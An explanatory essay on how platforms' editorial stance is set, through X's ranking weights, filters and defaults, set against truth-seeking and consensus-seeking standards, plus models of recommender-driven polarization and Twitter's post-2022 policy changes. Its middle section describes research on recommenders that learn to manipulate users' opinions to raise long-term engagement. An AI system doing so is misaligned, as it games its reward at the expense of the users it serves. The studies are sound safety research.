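# Truth-seeking and consensus-seeking in platform design: how social networks, recommender systems and chatbots change their editorial stance

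## What an editorial stance is, and two standards for it

Social networks and chatbots choose what their users see. A social network has far more posts than anyone could read, so it picks a few dozen and orders them. A chatbot writes one of the many answers it could give. A platform's editorial stance is the pattern in what it promotes, demotes, removes, labels or asserts, whether or not anyone intended it. A newspaper's stance comes from editors whom readers can name, while most of a platform's stance comes from software settings that the owner can change for every user at once, often without an announcement.

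People who argue about such changes usually disagree about what a platform should aim at. Some want it to favour what is true. Others distrust anyone who claims to know what is true, and want it to favour what people on different sides can accept. What either aim would involve depends on how a feed is put together.

### How a feed is made

A recommender chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react. These reactions (clicks, likes, replies, reposts, viewing time) are called engagement. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the common template, in which a model trained on records of past behaviour scores each pair of user and item, and the system shows the top-scoring items in descending order.

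X, formerly Twitter, makes a good worked case because it has published large parts of its recommender, first in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. When a user opened the feed named For You, the 2023 system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. A simple model thinned the pool. A larger neural network then estimated, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user would like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

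$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that reaction, and $S$ is the post's score. Filters applied before and after scoring remove duplicates, old posts and posts flagged as unsafe. The user sees the remaining posts in order of score, with advertisements mixed in.

In 2023 the weights in Twitter's engagement formula were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet (now a repost) and 0.5 for a like. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that no major platform had published its formula before. He added that Twitter kept the weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusted them so often. It had already replaced the first published set by the time he wrote.

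Suppose a user has two candidate posts, with invented probabilities. Post A shows a restored steam engine. Post B mocks a politician.

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.385 | 0.300 |
| Post B | 10% | 2% | 3% | 0.475 | 0.220 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 1.0 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.385, and post B scores higher because its predicted probability of a reply is higher. Lowering the reply weight to 5 reverses the order, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. The two posts tie at a weight of 9.

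X published a reply weight of 5 on 13 August 2026, in a release much fuller than its earlier ones. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the other weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a quote and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights are far larger: −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight is multiplied by the chance that the particular viewer will take that action. The chance of a report is on average less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so the report term on average subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. X added a note the day after the release to correct the many readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

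These weights have since changed. In the thread *X AI Algorithm Update*, Mick, a user who reads each code release with an AI model's help, reports that a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72 by about the end of November 2026, after four increases since August. A reply between two people who follow each other had a weight of 20. This is one user's reading and may contain errors, but it is consistent with Narayanan's remark about how often platforms adjust their weights.

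Changing the weights may matter less in practice than the example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election, and swapped in the August 2026 weights for replies and quotes. The new order correlated with the old one at 0.995, where 1 means identical. Presumably the posts that draw replies mostly draw likes too, so few pairs resemble the steam engine and the politician. However, their simulation covers only four reactions and leaves out the large negative weights.

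### Where a stance can enter

Li and Gao distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts and can be accurate or inaccurate, from its weights, which are "a judgment made by the platform" about what each reaction is worth. That judgment can favour some sources even if nobody had them in mind. Among election posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% on posts linking to mainstream news. Any weight on replies therefore affects the two groups differently. When Li and Gao tried 2,083 other sets of weights in their simulation, about three quarters shifted exposure towards the low-credibility posts.

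Removal rules are a second way for an editorial stance to enter a platform. X runs a visibility system separate from its ranking, and it applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the August 2026 code, counts 26 checks that no longer apply once the viewer follows the author. So an author can keep getting the usual reactions from followers while strangers stop seeing the posts. The same code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the statute quoted above it, so in that case the stance came from a legislature.

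Most of these rules act on labels, so their effects depend on who or what assigns the labels. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the feed in X's 2025 code release back to its inputs. They found that Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, could attach 13 annotations to each post, and that some of these fed filters for spam, gore, violence and adult content. The release does not define "spam", "slop" or "low quality"; the criteria are inside the model, and the code receives only the resulting labels. One annotation marks a post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for statistics. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that reads it, though they could not see the company's unreleased systems.

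Account verification can also be part of an editorial stance. The blue checkmark once meant that Twitter had confirmed who an account belonged to, but under Musk it became part of a paid subscription. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the table above, doubling post B's score at the lower reply weight would raise it from 0.22 to 0.44 and return it to first place. Narayanan warned that a doubled score should not be read as a doubled audience, because reach also depends on how users react. The platform had stopped using the explicit multipliers by the 2025 release. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but Bekavac and Mayer could not determine its effect.

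X also makes choices through its defaults. The app opens on For You, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and users who want a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) have to switch. In the code, a default multiplier of 0.75 lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Many other features have an on/off switch, but only the company knows which are on, and the setting can differ between groups of users. The August 2026 release supplied some of what Bekavac and Mayer had listed as missing, above all the weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

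A chatbot's editorial stance comes from its training and its system prompt rather than from sorting a list. The developer chooses the texts the model learns from. People or other models then grade sample answers, and further training makes the chatbot favour the kinds of answers they graded highly. Later the provider writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before any user's message. Retraining takes weeks and a great deal of computing, but the provider can edit the system prompt in minutes. Adding one sentence, such as an instruction to give both sides of every political question, can change the answers that all users get.

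### Two standards

A truth-seeking design selects content or answers by how well evidence supports them, even if many users disagree. A fact-checking programme that labels a popular claim false is one attempt at this. However, someone has to weigh the evidence, and users who distrust the fact-checkers will distrust their labels.

A consensus-seeking design selects content by how widely people accept it. It needs a record of who approved the content, but nobody has to judge the evidence. "Consensus" has two common meanings here, and much of the disagreement over platforms comes from confusing them.

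Consensus can mean agreement among users who usually disagree with each other. Ranking posts by this kind of agreement is called bridging, and the best-known example is Community Notes, the feature through which X's users add context to posts. Consensus can also mean agreement among experts or officials, to whom the platform then defers.

A claim that a platform "follows the consensus" means little unless it specifies whose consensus. Expert agreement and agreement across political camps can lead to different decisions. Nearly all climate scientists accept that human activity is warming the planet, while American conservatives and liberals are divided on it. A platform that followed expert agreement would state the point as fact, while one that waited for both camps to agree might say nothing. Experts and officials can also disagree. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on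 Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed a public appeal to take airborne spread seriously, and the WHO changed its guidance in 2021. A platform that followed officials would have demoted the scientists' view for a while.

Ranking by engagement meets neither standard. The formula has no term for evidence. It doesn't measure agreement either, because each score predicts how a single viewer will react, and a reply counts the same whether it is thanks, a correction or an insult. A Stanford-led study, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that X's feed treats outrage as a sign of interest and shows more posts that provoke it.

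A platform could still use engagement data to favour truth. Li and Gao propose a gate that holds a post's score down until the model predicts enough replies and quotes, reasoning that writing a response takes more thought than tapping a button. In their simulation, the gate cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8% without using information about which sites the posts linked to. That gain is modest and depends on replies being thoughtful, which the Stanford finding gives some reason to doubt.

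### When agreement is evidence of truth

The two standards would be rivals only in theory if agreement reliably tracked truth. The classic result on when it does comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Take an odd number $n$ of people judging a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

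$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. Three raters who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 65% of the time, 11 about 75%, and 101 about 98%. If $p$ is below one half, as on a question where most people start from the same misconception, the probability falls towards 0 as the group grows. With 101 raters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is correct about 2% of the time.

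The independence condition is the harder one to satisfy online, where users read the same posts and see each other's likes. Suppose the 101 raters, each right 60% of the time, belong to five blocs of about equal size, and everyone in a bloc copies its leader. Then there are only five independent judgments, and the majority is right about 68% of the time. Experts have a milder form of this problem. They are right more often than the public on questions in their field, but they share teachers and journals, so a hundred of them may hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

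This is also the best argument for looking at agreement between opponents in particular. Suppose a claim flatters the left and has a 50% chance of being true before anyone rates it. Left-leaning raters accept such claims 90% of the time whether or not they are true, so their approval is not evidence of truth. Right-leaning raters accept 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. If one rater from each side approves, the probability that the claim is true rises to 75%, entirely because of the right-leaning rater's approval. More approvals from the left would leave it at 75%. The argument fails for mistakes that both camps share, and it does not help identify true claims that one camp refuses to accept.

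Condorcet's raters vote once and never talk. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled what happens when people keep gathering evidence and sharing it. His scientists choose between two treatments, one of them slightly better. In each round, they test the treatment that currently looks best to them, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, a run of unlucky results for the better treatment reaches the whole community at once. All of them may drop it, and then nobody produces the data that would show the mistake. If the scientists are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some keep testing the better treatment for longer. Such communities take longer to agree but are more often right when they do.

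Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. A study of more than a thousand patients in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on a bacterial cause until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and two options that are almost equally good. On easier questions, fast and complete sharing does little harm. The first hours of a breaking news story are more like the hard case, because there is little evidence and everyone sees the same few posts.

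## Models of how recommenders could split users into camps

In Zollman's model, scientists go wrong when they all hear the same evidence at once. The more common worry about social networks is that recommenders show people such different things that they drift into opposed camps. There are two main accounts of how this could happen. In one, a recommender plans ahead and changes its users so that they click more. In the other, it keeps showing people what they already like, and their views drift as an unplanned side effect.

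### Why predictable users pay

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the planning argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Its core, as Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, summarise it, is that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. Spelled out, the argument runs:

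1. A company rewards its recommender for total engagement over a long period, rather than for the next click alone.
2. What people see changes what they will click on later.
3. Committed partisans are easier to predict than moderates. They reliably click on posts that favour their side, while a moderate's clicks depend more on the topic and the author.
4. Fewer recommendations miss when users are easy to predict, so these users produce more engagement.
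5. A recommender that turns moderates into partisans therefore earns more reward, and training that searches for reward will tend to find this strategy. Nobody at the company has to intend it.

In step 4, the recommender gains from users who almost always click on some particular kind of item. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worthless to the platform.

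An example with invented numbers shows why the planning matters. A moderate clicks neutral items with probability 0.4 and partisan items with probability 0.3. After seeing three partisan items, the same user clicks partisan items with probability 0.8. Over ten rounds, neutral items yield 10 × 0.4 = 4 expected clicks. The partisan route yields

$$3 \times 0.3 + 7 \times 0.8 = 6.5$$

A recommender that looks one round ahead always shows the neutral item, which has 0.4 expected clicks against 0.3 for the partisan item. A recommender that looks four rounds ahead already does slightly better by taking the partisan route, with 1.7 expected clicks against 1.6. Suppose instead that the session never ends and a click one round later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of a click now. The partisan route then has the higher expected total whenever $\gamma^3$ is above 0.2, which means $\gamma$ above about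 0.585. Designers of long-horizon systems usually choose values of 0.9 or more, well above this threshold.

Step 2 is the weak point. If the three partisan items raised the user's click probability to only 0.44, the partisan route would yield 3.98 clicks over ten rounds and would no longer be worth taking.

### Hidden incentives

The example suggests an easy fix, training recommenders only on the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether such training reliably keeps algorithms from learning to change their users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the population it makes predictions about. The paper distinguishes between whether an incentive to change users exists, because doing so would raise the algorithm's score, and whether a given training method would teach the algorithm to act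 on it. Short-sighted training normally leaves the incentive in place but keeps the algorithm from learning to act on it.

The simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds one point. Constant cooperation therefore scores higher, averaging 0 points per round compared with −0.5 for constant defection. An agent trained only on its present reward should defect, and with ordinary training the agents nearly always did.

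Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its present reward, which had not changed, but copies that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Even without population-based training, one common learning method settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, because its estimates mixed the benefit of its last move with the benefit of its current one.

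Something similar could happen at a company whose recommenders look only one click ahead. If the company tries several versions for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it is selecting for engagement over the whole month, and it could end up keeping a version that happens to make users more partisan.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a topic at the top of the page raised users' interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift further and changed the user base faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The drift was built into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can speed it up but doesn't show whether real readers drift. The team proposed rotating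 learners between separate groups of users so that no learner benefits from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

The departures matter because a platform can end up with predictable users without changing anyone's mind. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. Members of one group have a 50% chance of getting a recommendation that keeps them on the platform, while members of the other have a 40% chance. Users who don't get one leave, and the newcomers who replace them resemble those who remain. The group with the 40% chance eventually shrinks to a small fraction of the users, so a survey would find that the platform's users had become more alike.

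### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and learn from the rewards, including rewards that arrive much later. They call it user tampering when such a system manipulates users' opinions through its recommendations to increase long-term engagement. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering when it sometimes recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations could not change people.

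In the simulation, a recommender recommends 30 items to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A moderately left-wing user, for example, starts with click probabilities of 30%, 25% and 10% for the three sources. Each item from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%.

During roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained recommender tried out left-wing and centrist items on left-wing users. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing items, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It followed the same pattern with left and right swapped for right-wing users, and it treated users who were not part of its training in the same way.

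Two details limit how far these results support Russell's argument. The recommender made partisan users more committed but left the centrist user alone, because the simulation contained no way of making a centrist more partisan. Also, a crude alternative performed about as well by recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because the system kept converging on tampering when they retrained it, even though a harmless policy was nearly as good. But it also means that a company would have given up little by using the harmless policy.

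### Estimating the shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and colleagues including Dragan and Russell, proposed a way for a platform to check, before releasing a recommender, how it would change users' preferences. The platform trains a model on logs of what users were shown and what they chose. The model infers how those users' preferences have been changing, then simulates how they would change under the new recommender. The platform compares the simulated change with a shift it considers safe.

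They use two such baselines: the preferences users had at the start, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items, which the paper calls the natural shift. For each baseline, they score the items users actually chose by how much those users would have valued them with the baseline preferences. Adding these scores to the training reward penalises the recommender for moving people away from the baselines.

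They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were less random in some regions of the preference space, so that users there were easier to serve. The figures are cumulative scores:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by starting preferences | Same items, judged by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
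| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users would have got nothing out of their new choices under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but also reduced engagement by about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The one-step recommender looked safe, but it pushed users towards the same region as the long-horizon one, only less strongly.

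The method depends on how well the platform can model its users. When Carroll and colleagues evaluated the long-horizon recommender with the learned model of users instead of the true one, its combined score was 8.91 rather than 6.33. The learned model overestimated this manipulative system's score, although it still ranked the penalised system well ahead. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

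It is also unclear which changes a platform should penalise. Ashton and Franklin object that random recommendations are a poor stand-in for how preferences would develop naturally, and that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They propose asking users which preferences they want to have, but concede that a recommender might then influence those wishes instead. People also sometimes change their political views because they have seen good evidence. A penalty on every departure from the starting point would discourage such changes, which a truth-seeking design would allow.

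### A feedback loop that needs no planning

The other mechanism works even if a recommender never looks past the next item. De Pasquale and colleagues present it in its simplest form. A user's opinion on some topic is a number $x$ between 0 and 1. At each step the recommender shows an item with stance $r$, and the opinion moves part of the way towards it:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t$$

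Here $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, is the strength of the item's influence. The recommender shows an item with stance 1 to everyone above 0.5 and an item with stance 0 to everyone else. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten items, and they keep moving towards 1 and 0.

De Pasquale and colleagues suggest showing a random item some of the time, which keeps opinions away from the extremes but reduces engagement somewhat. The effect on opinions is fairly small when few items are random. If one item in five is random, the average stance shown to a user on the upper side is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the user's opinion settles there on average. The two camps then end up about 0.8 apart instead of 1.

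Almost all of this model's results depend on the recommender having only extreme items to show. If it could match each user's stance exactly, $r_t$ would equal $x_t$ and nobody's opinion would move. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, point out that earlier models reached opposite conclusions for roughly this reason. Those with only two extreme stances produced polarization, while one with a full range of stances produced no change in the overall distribution of opinion.

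Davidson and Ye therefore varied the number of stances. They simulated 500 users over 1,000 steps, and let each user like, dislike or stop watching an item. Each user's opinion stayed partly anchored to its starting point. With two stances, users watched and liked more than 90% of what they saw, and their opinions split towards the two ends. With three to nine stances, a single mild item usually went viral and drew opinions together. With eleven or more, most users could find something close to their own view, and opinions changed little.

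Variety protected users less when the recommender stuck more strictly to what each user had engaged with before. With 21 stances and a strict recommender, users who started out mostly moderate ended up about 34% further from the average opinion, while a population that was already polarized moved slightly closer together.

Polarization also depended on the weight given to popularity. It rose when users' own histories counted for more than half of an item's score and fell when likes from the whole population did. Ranking by popularity differs from bridging because a like counts the same whoever gives it. It moderated opinion in the simulation because viral items were nearly always close to neutral. That may often be false on real platforms, since a Stanford study found that X's feed shows more of the posts that provoke outrage.

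### Which comes first, segregation or extremity?

In these models, users change their opinions but not whom they follow. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users who can change both. They shift their opinions towards posts fairly close to their own views and ignore the rest. They also sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and instead follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with.

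Whether opinions polarized before or after the network split depended on the recommender. With recommenders that suggest posts from accounts sharing many connections with the user, opinions typically polarized first. With recommenders that pick posts close to the user's own opinion, the network typically split into like-minded groups first, while overall opinion was still fairly mixed, at least when influence and unfollowing were about equally strong. Polarization then came later but was more intense.

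A plausible reason is that agreeable posts in this model sort the network quickly but change opinions slowly. They give users plenty of like-minded people to follow, but a post that matches what someone already thinks hardly changes their opinion. Once the groups have separated, little connects them.

If this is right, a study that finds moderate opinions on a platform may simply have been done too early. Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms should vary the content people see while the network is still mixed, and focus on the connections between people once it has begun to separate. In their simulations, reposting makes the separation worse. It amplifies small differences of opinion that would otherwise have had no consequences, even though it carries posts beyond the author's followers.

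### Creators who adapt, and users made of language models

Creators respond to recommenders as well. In the model from *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026), creators move towards the opinions of the audience they reach, while users move towards the creators they watch and towards their friends. With 600 users and 50 creators, a recommender that always aimed for the closest match produced distinct clusters of users around creators, and the clusters became sharper over time.

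Friends' influence worked against the clustering, since many users knew people in other clusters. Schüepp and colleagues used this to design a recommender that targets the average opinion of a user's wider circle. Including people up to three steps away in the network removed most of the clustering and kept satisfaction high, but extending the circle to six steps reduced satisfaction sharply. However, they define satisfaction as closeness between a user's opinion and the item, so no one in the model can enjoy a post that challenges their views. Their clusters are groups that are easy to tell apart, but the groups need not be extreme and there need not be exactly two. They also ran the model on the real friendship network of 4,039 Facebook users, but still invented the opinions and the way they changed.

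A newer kind of simulation replaces the update rule with a language model. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user one of 11 opinion levels and a degree of stubbornness, both described in words. At each step, the language model writes a post for one user, then decides whether each recipient's opinion changes. An aggressive post can therefore have a different effect from a polite one with the same stance, which a numerical rule cannot capture.

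One study used a language model to simulate users and compared a network without recommendations with two kinds of recommender, one that adds connections between users and one that shows single posts to people outside the author's network. Average polarization and extremity were modestly higher with either recommender than without one, by up to 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1. Part of the difference may arise because both recommenders also show each post to more people. It is also unclear whether a language model changes its stated opinion for the same reasons as a person. The simulated users had no memory of earlier posts, so resentment, for instance, could not build up over time.

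### How well the assumptions hold

The models make different assumptions about how people react to a post from the other side. In the simple feedback loop, their views move towards it. In Zhao and colleagues' model, users ignore the post if it is too far from their own view, and may unfollow its author. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, partisans become more committed to their own side, an assumption based on a 2018 experiment with Twitter users by Christopher Bail and colleagues. All three assumptions can produce polarization, so a simulation that ends in polarization is weak evidence for any of them. The differences matter much more when choosing a remedy. Mixing in opposing posts moderates people in the feedback loop, has no effect on users who ignore distant views, and is how the tampering recommender polarizes its users.

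The models also mostly assume that people click on what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes engage with posts because the posts offend or enrage them. A recommender trained on such clicks might show people many of the other side's most irritating posts, so their feeds would not look like echo chambers.

Sources differ on whether deployed systems plan far enough ahead for Russell's argument to apply. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning improved the performance of real recommenders, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook had begun to use it. But De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods remain largely experimental and that few production systems use them. Both accounts could be true if a few large companies use reinforcement learning in parts of their systems. For example, one of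 the two Facebook systems that Kasirzadeh and Evans cite controls how often users receive something rather than which posts they see. X's published formula scores each post by the viewer's predicted reactions to that post, which is closer to looking one step ahead. So the planning argument probably describes a risk of future systems better than it explains the polarization of the past decade. The feedback loop doesn't require such planning, and selection between versions of a system could reintroduce some long-term optimization.

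Camps could also form without a recommender. In Zhao and colleagues' model, users choose whom to unfollow, and some earlier models they cite produce fragmentation through rapid unfollowing and refollowing even when people see random content. In such a model, switching to a chronological feed would not solve the problem, because users would still choose the accounts in it.

In *How Digital Media Drive Affective Polarization through Partisan Sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, attributes polarization to contact with distant people rather than isolation in echo chambers. In his model, people adopt traits from others who resemble them, so every interaction makes two people more alike. If people interact only with their neighbours, local differences develop that cut across party lines. Interaction with people far away aligns these differences with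 party and divides society into two blocs.

Suppose churchgoers vote left and hunters vote right in one town, while the reverse is true in another. As long as people talk locally, partisans in each town share a church or a hobby with some of their opponents elsewhere, and no national pattern forms. Once they go online, voters in both towns pick up habits and opinions from people everywhere who vote the same way. Eventually religion, hobbies and taste in music all signal which side someone is on. This sorting can increase affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other, even if nobody's position on any single issue has become more extreme.

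If recommenders divide people by isolating them, as the echo-chamber account holds, the most divided users should have the narrowest feeds. If wider contact divides people, as in Törnberg's account, they could see plenty of their opponents' posts and still split into two camps. Researchers can use a model to derive predictions like these, to show that a mechanism can produce a split, or to show that a conclusion depends on an unnoticed assumption, such as the number of available stances. They cannot use it to determine which mechanism is at work on a given platform.

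Such a model also cannot establish how large the effect is. In the simple feedback loop, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the drift from 0.52 to 0.83 take about 1,050 items instead of ten, which gives a user's friends, job and other news sources time to matter more than the feed. Platform records can show what people saw and whom they unfollowed, and in what order. But people with different opinions also choose different things to read, so these records alone cannot show how much the feed changed anyone. Measuring that requires varying the feed itself, as researchers did when they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological version.

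## What platforms changed after new owners or new policies

Researchers can seldom vary a large platform's feed, but its owner can at any time. The records owners leave, such as rulebooks, code, staff numbers and answers to regulators, make it possible to compare three cases. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and changed its rules, staff and ranking. A US law forced ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to hand most of the app's American business to other investors in January 2026. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 under Mark Zuckerberg, who had controlled the company since its founding, so a change of owner cannot explain the looser rules.

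### Twitter before the sale

Before Musk bought Twitter, the company removed or labelled posts under detailed rules on hateful conduct, elections and COVID-19. It mostly deferred to health authorities on medical claims, so that part of its policy sought consensus among experts and officials.

Conservatives complained that the rules, and the staff who applied them, favoured the left, and pointed above all to two decisions. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. It reversed the block within days, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called it wrong. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter permanently suspended Donald Trump, citing the risk of further incitement to violence.

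In December 2022 Musk gave internal records to a few journalists, who published them as the Twitter Files. One screenshot showed that the account of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, was marked "Do Not Amplify". João Magalhães, who studies platforms at the University of Manchester, dismisses the Files as an attempt to make a scandal out of widely known practices (*Musk Reinvented Platform Power. We Should Take Heed*, 2024). He is partly right, since Twitter had said publicly that it ranked some posts lower, but users could not find out whether their own accounts were marked this way. The new management seems to have kept the practice. Bekavac and Mayer found a safety label named DoNotAmplify in the 2023 code and, unchanged, in the 2025 code. Neither release includes an explanation of what triggers it.

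Twitter suspended more conservatives than liberals, but a neutral rule against misinformation could have produced much of that gap. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active users after the 2020 election. Those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. The study cannot show why Twitter suspended any particular user.

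### New rules and fewer staff

In April 2022, Musk wrote that by free speech he meant whatever the law allows, and that to be trustworthy Twitter had to be politically neutral, upsetting the far right and the far left equally. In November, shortly after taking over, he wrote that Twitter had to become the most accurate source of information about the world. These aims conflict, because a platform that permits every lawful post will carry many false ones, and pursuing accuracy may upset one side more than the other.

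Twitter's sale to Elon Musk closed on 27 October 2022, and on 4 November the company dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Nooze's blog post *Musk and the War on Legacy Media* says that an estimated 80% of content moderation staff left, along with the whole team of about 150 people who added context to trending news. X, as the company is now called, gave different figures to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which published them in January 2024. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the number of safety engineers at X fell by 80%, directly employed moderators by 52%, and contract moderators, a much larger group, by 12%. The company's own figures are better evidence than the blog post's estimate, and they suggest that X lost far more of its capacity to build safety systems than of its capacity to review posts.

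The day after the purchase, Musk promised a moderation council with widely diverse viewpoints and said no banned accounts would return before it met. The council never met, and Musk polled users instead. On 19 November about 52% of some 15 million votes favoured restoring Trump's account, and Musk restored it. A few days later 72% of a smaller vote favoured a general amnesty for suspended accounts that had not broken the law or sent "egregious spam". Magalhães calls these polls unrepresentative and easy to manipulate.

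The polls were also neither truth-seeking nor consensus-seeking. Whether to restore an account is not a question of fact, so Condorcet's theorem is no reason to defer to the majority. A 52% majority can also come almost entirely from one camp. The abandoned council would have been closer to consensus-seeking, at least if its members had needed to agree.

Twitter loosened its rules after the takeover. On 23 November 2022 it stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 claims, and in April 2023 it dropped its explicit rule against deliberately misgendering transgender people. *Two years after the takeover* (2024), a review of X's policies, notes that the removal of the misgendering rule made headlines while other changes went largely unnoticed. In early 2024 X brought back a weaker version of the rule that reduces the visibility of such posts where local law requires it.

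Paid blue checkmarks went on sale in November 2022 for about $8 a month. Impersonators bought them at once, and the company paused sales for a month. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the checkmark deceptive: users might mistake it for proof of identity. The other breaches concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the decision did not address ranking, even though the 2023 code openly boosted paying authors. The European consumer organisation BEUC has argued that posts boosted through a subscription may need to be labelled as advertisements.

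Some changes restricted what users could say. On 15 December 2022 Twitter suspended several journalists who had covered an account that tracked Musk's private jet. Musk accused them of revealing his location, and restored most of the accounts after another poll. On 18 December the company banned links to rival networks such as Instagram and Mastodon, then withdrew the ban almost immediately. The 2023 code contained settings for filtering posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses, but it does not show whether the company ever used them.

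### From removing posts to limiting their reach

On 18 November 2022 Musk summed up the new policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". Negative and hateful posts would stay up, but the platform would show them only to people who looked for them and would run no advertisements beside them. In April 2023 the company began visibly labelling some of the posts it had limited, which improved on the old practice by letting authors see that a post had been restricted.

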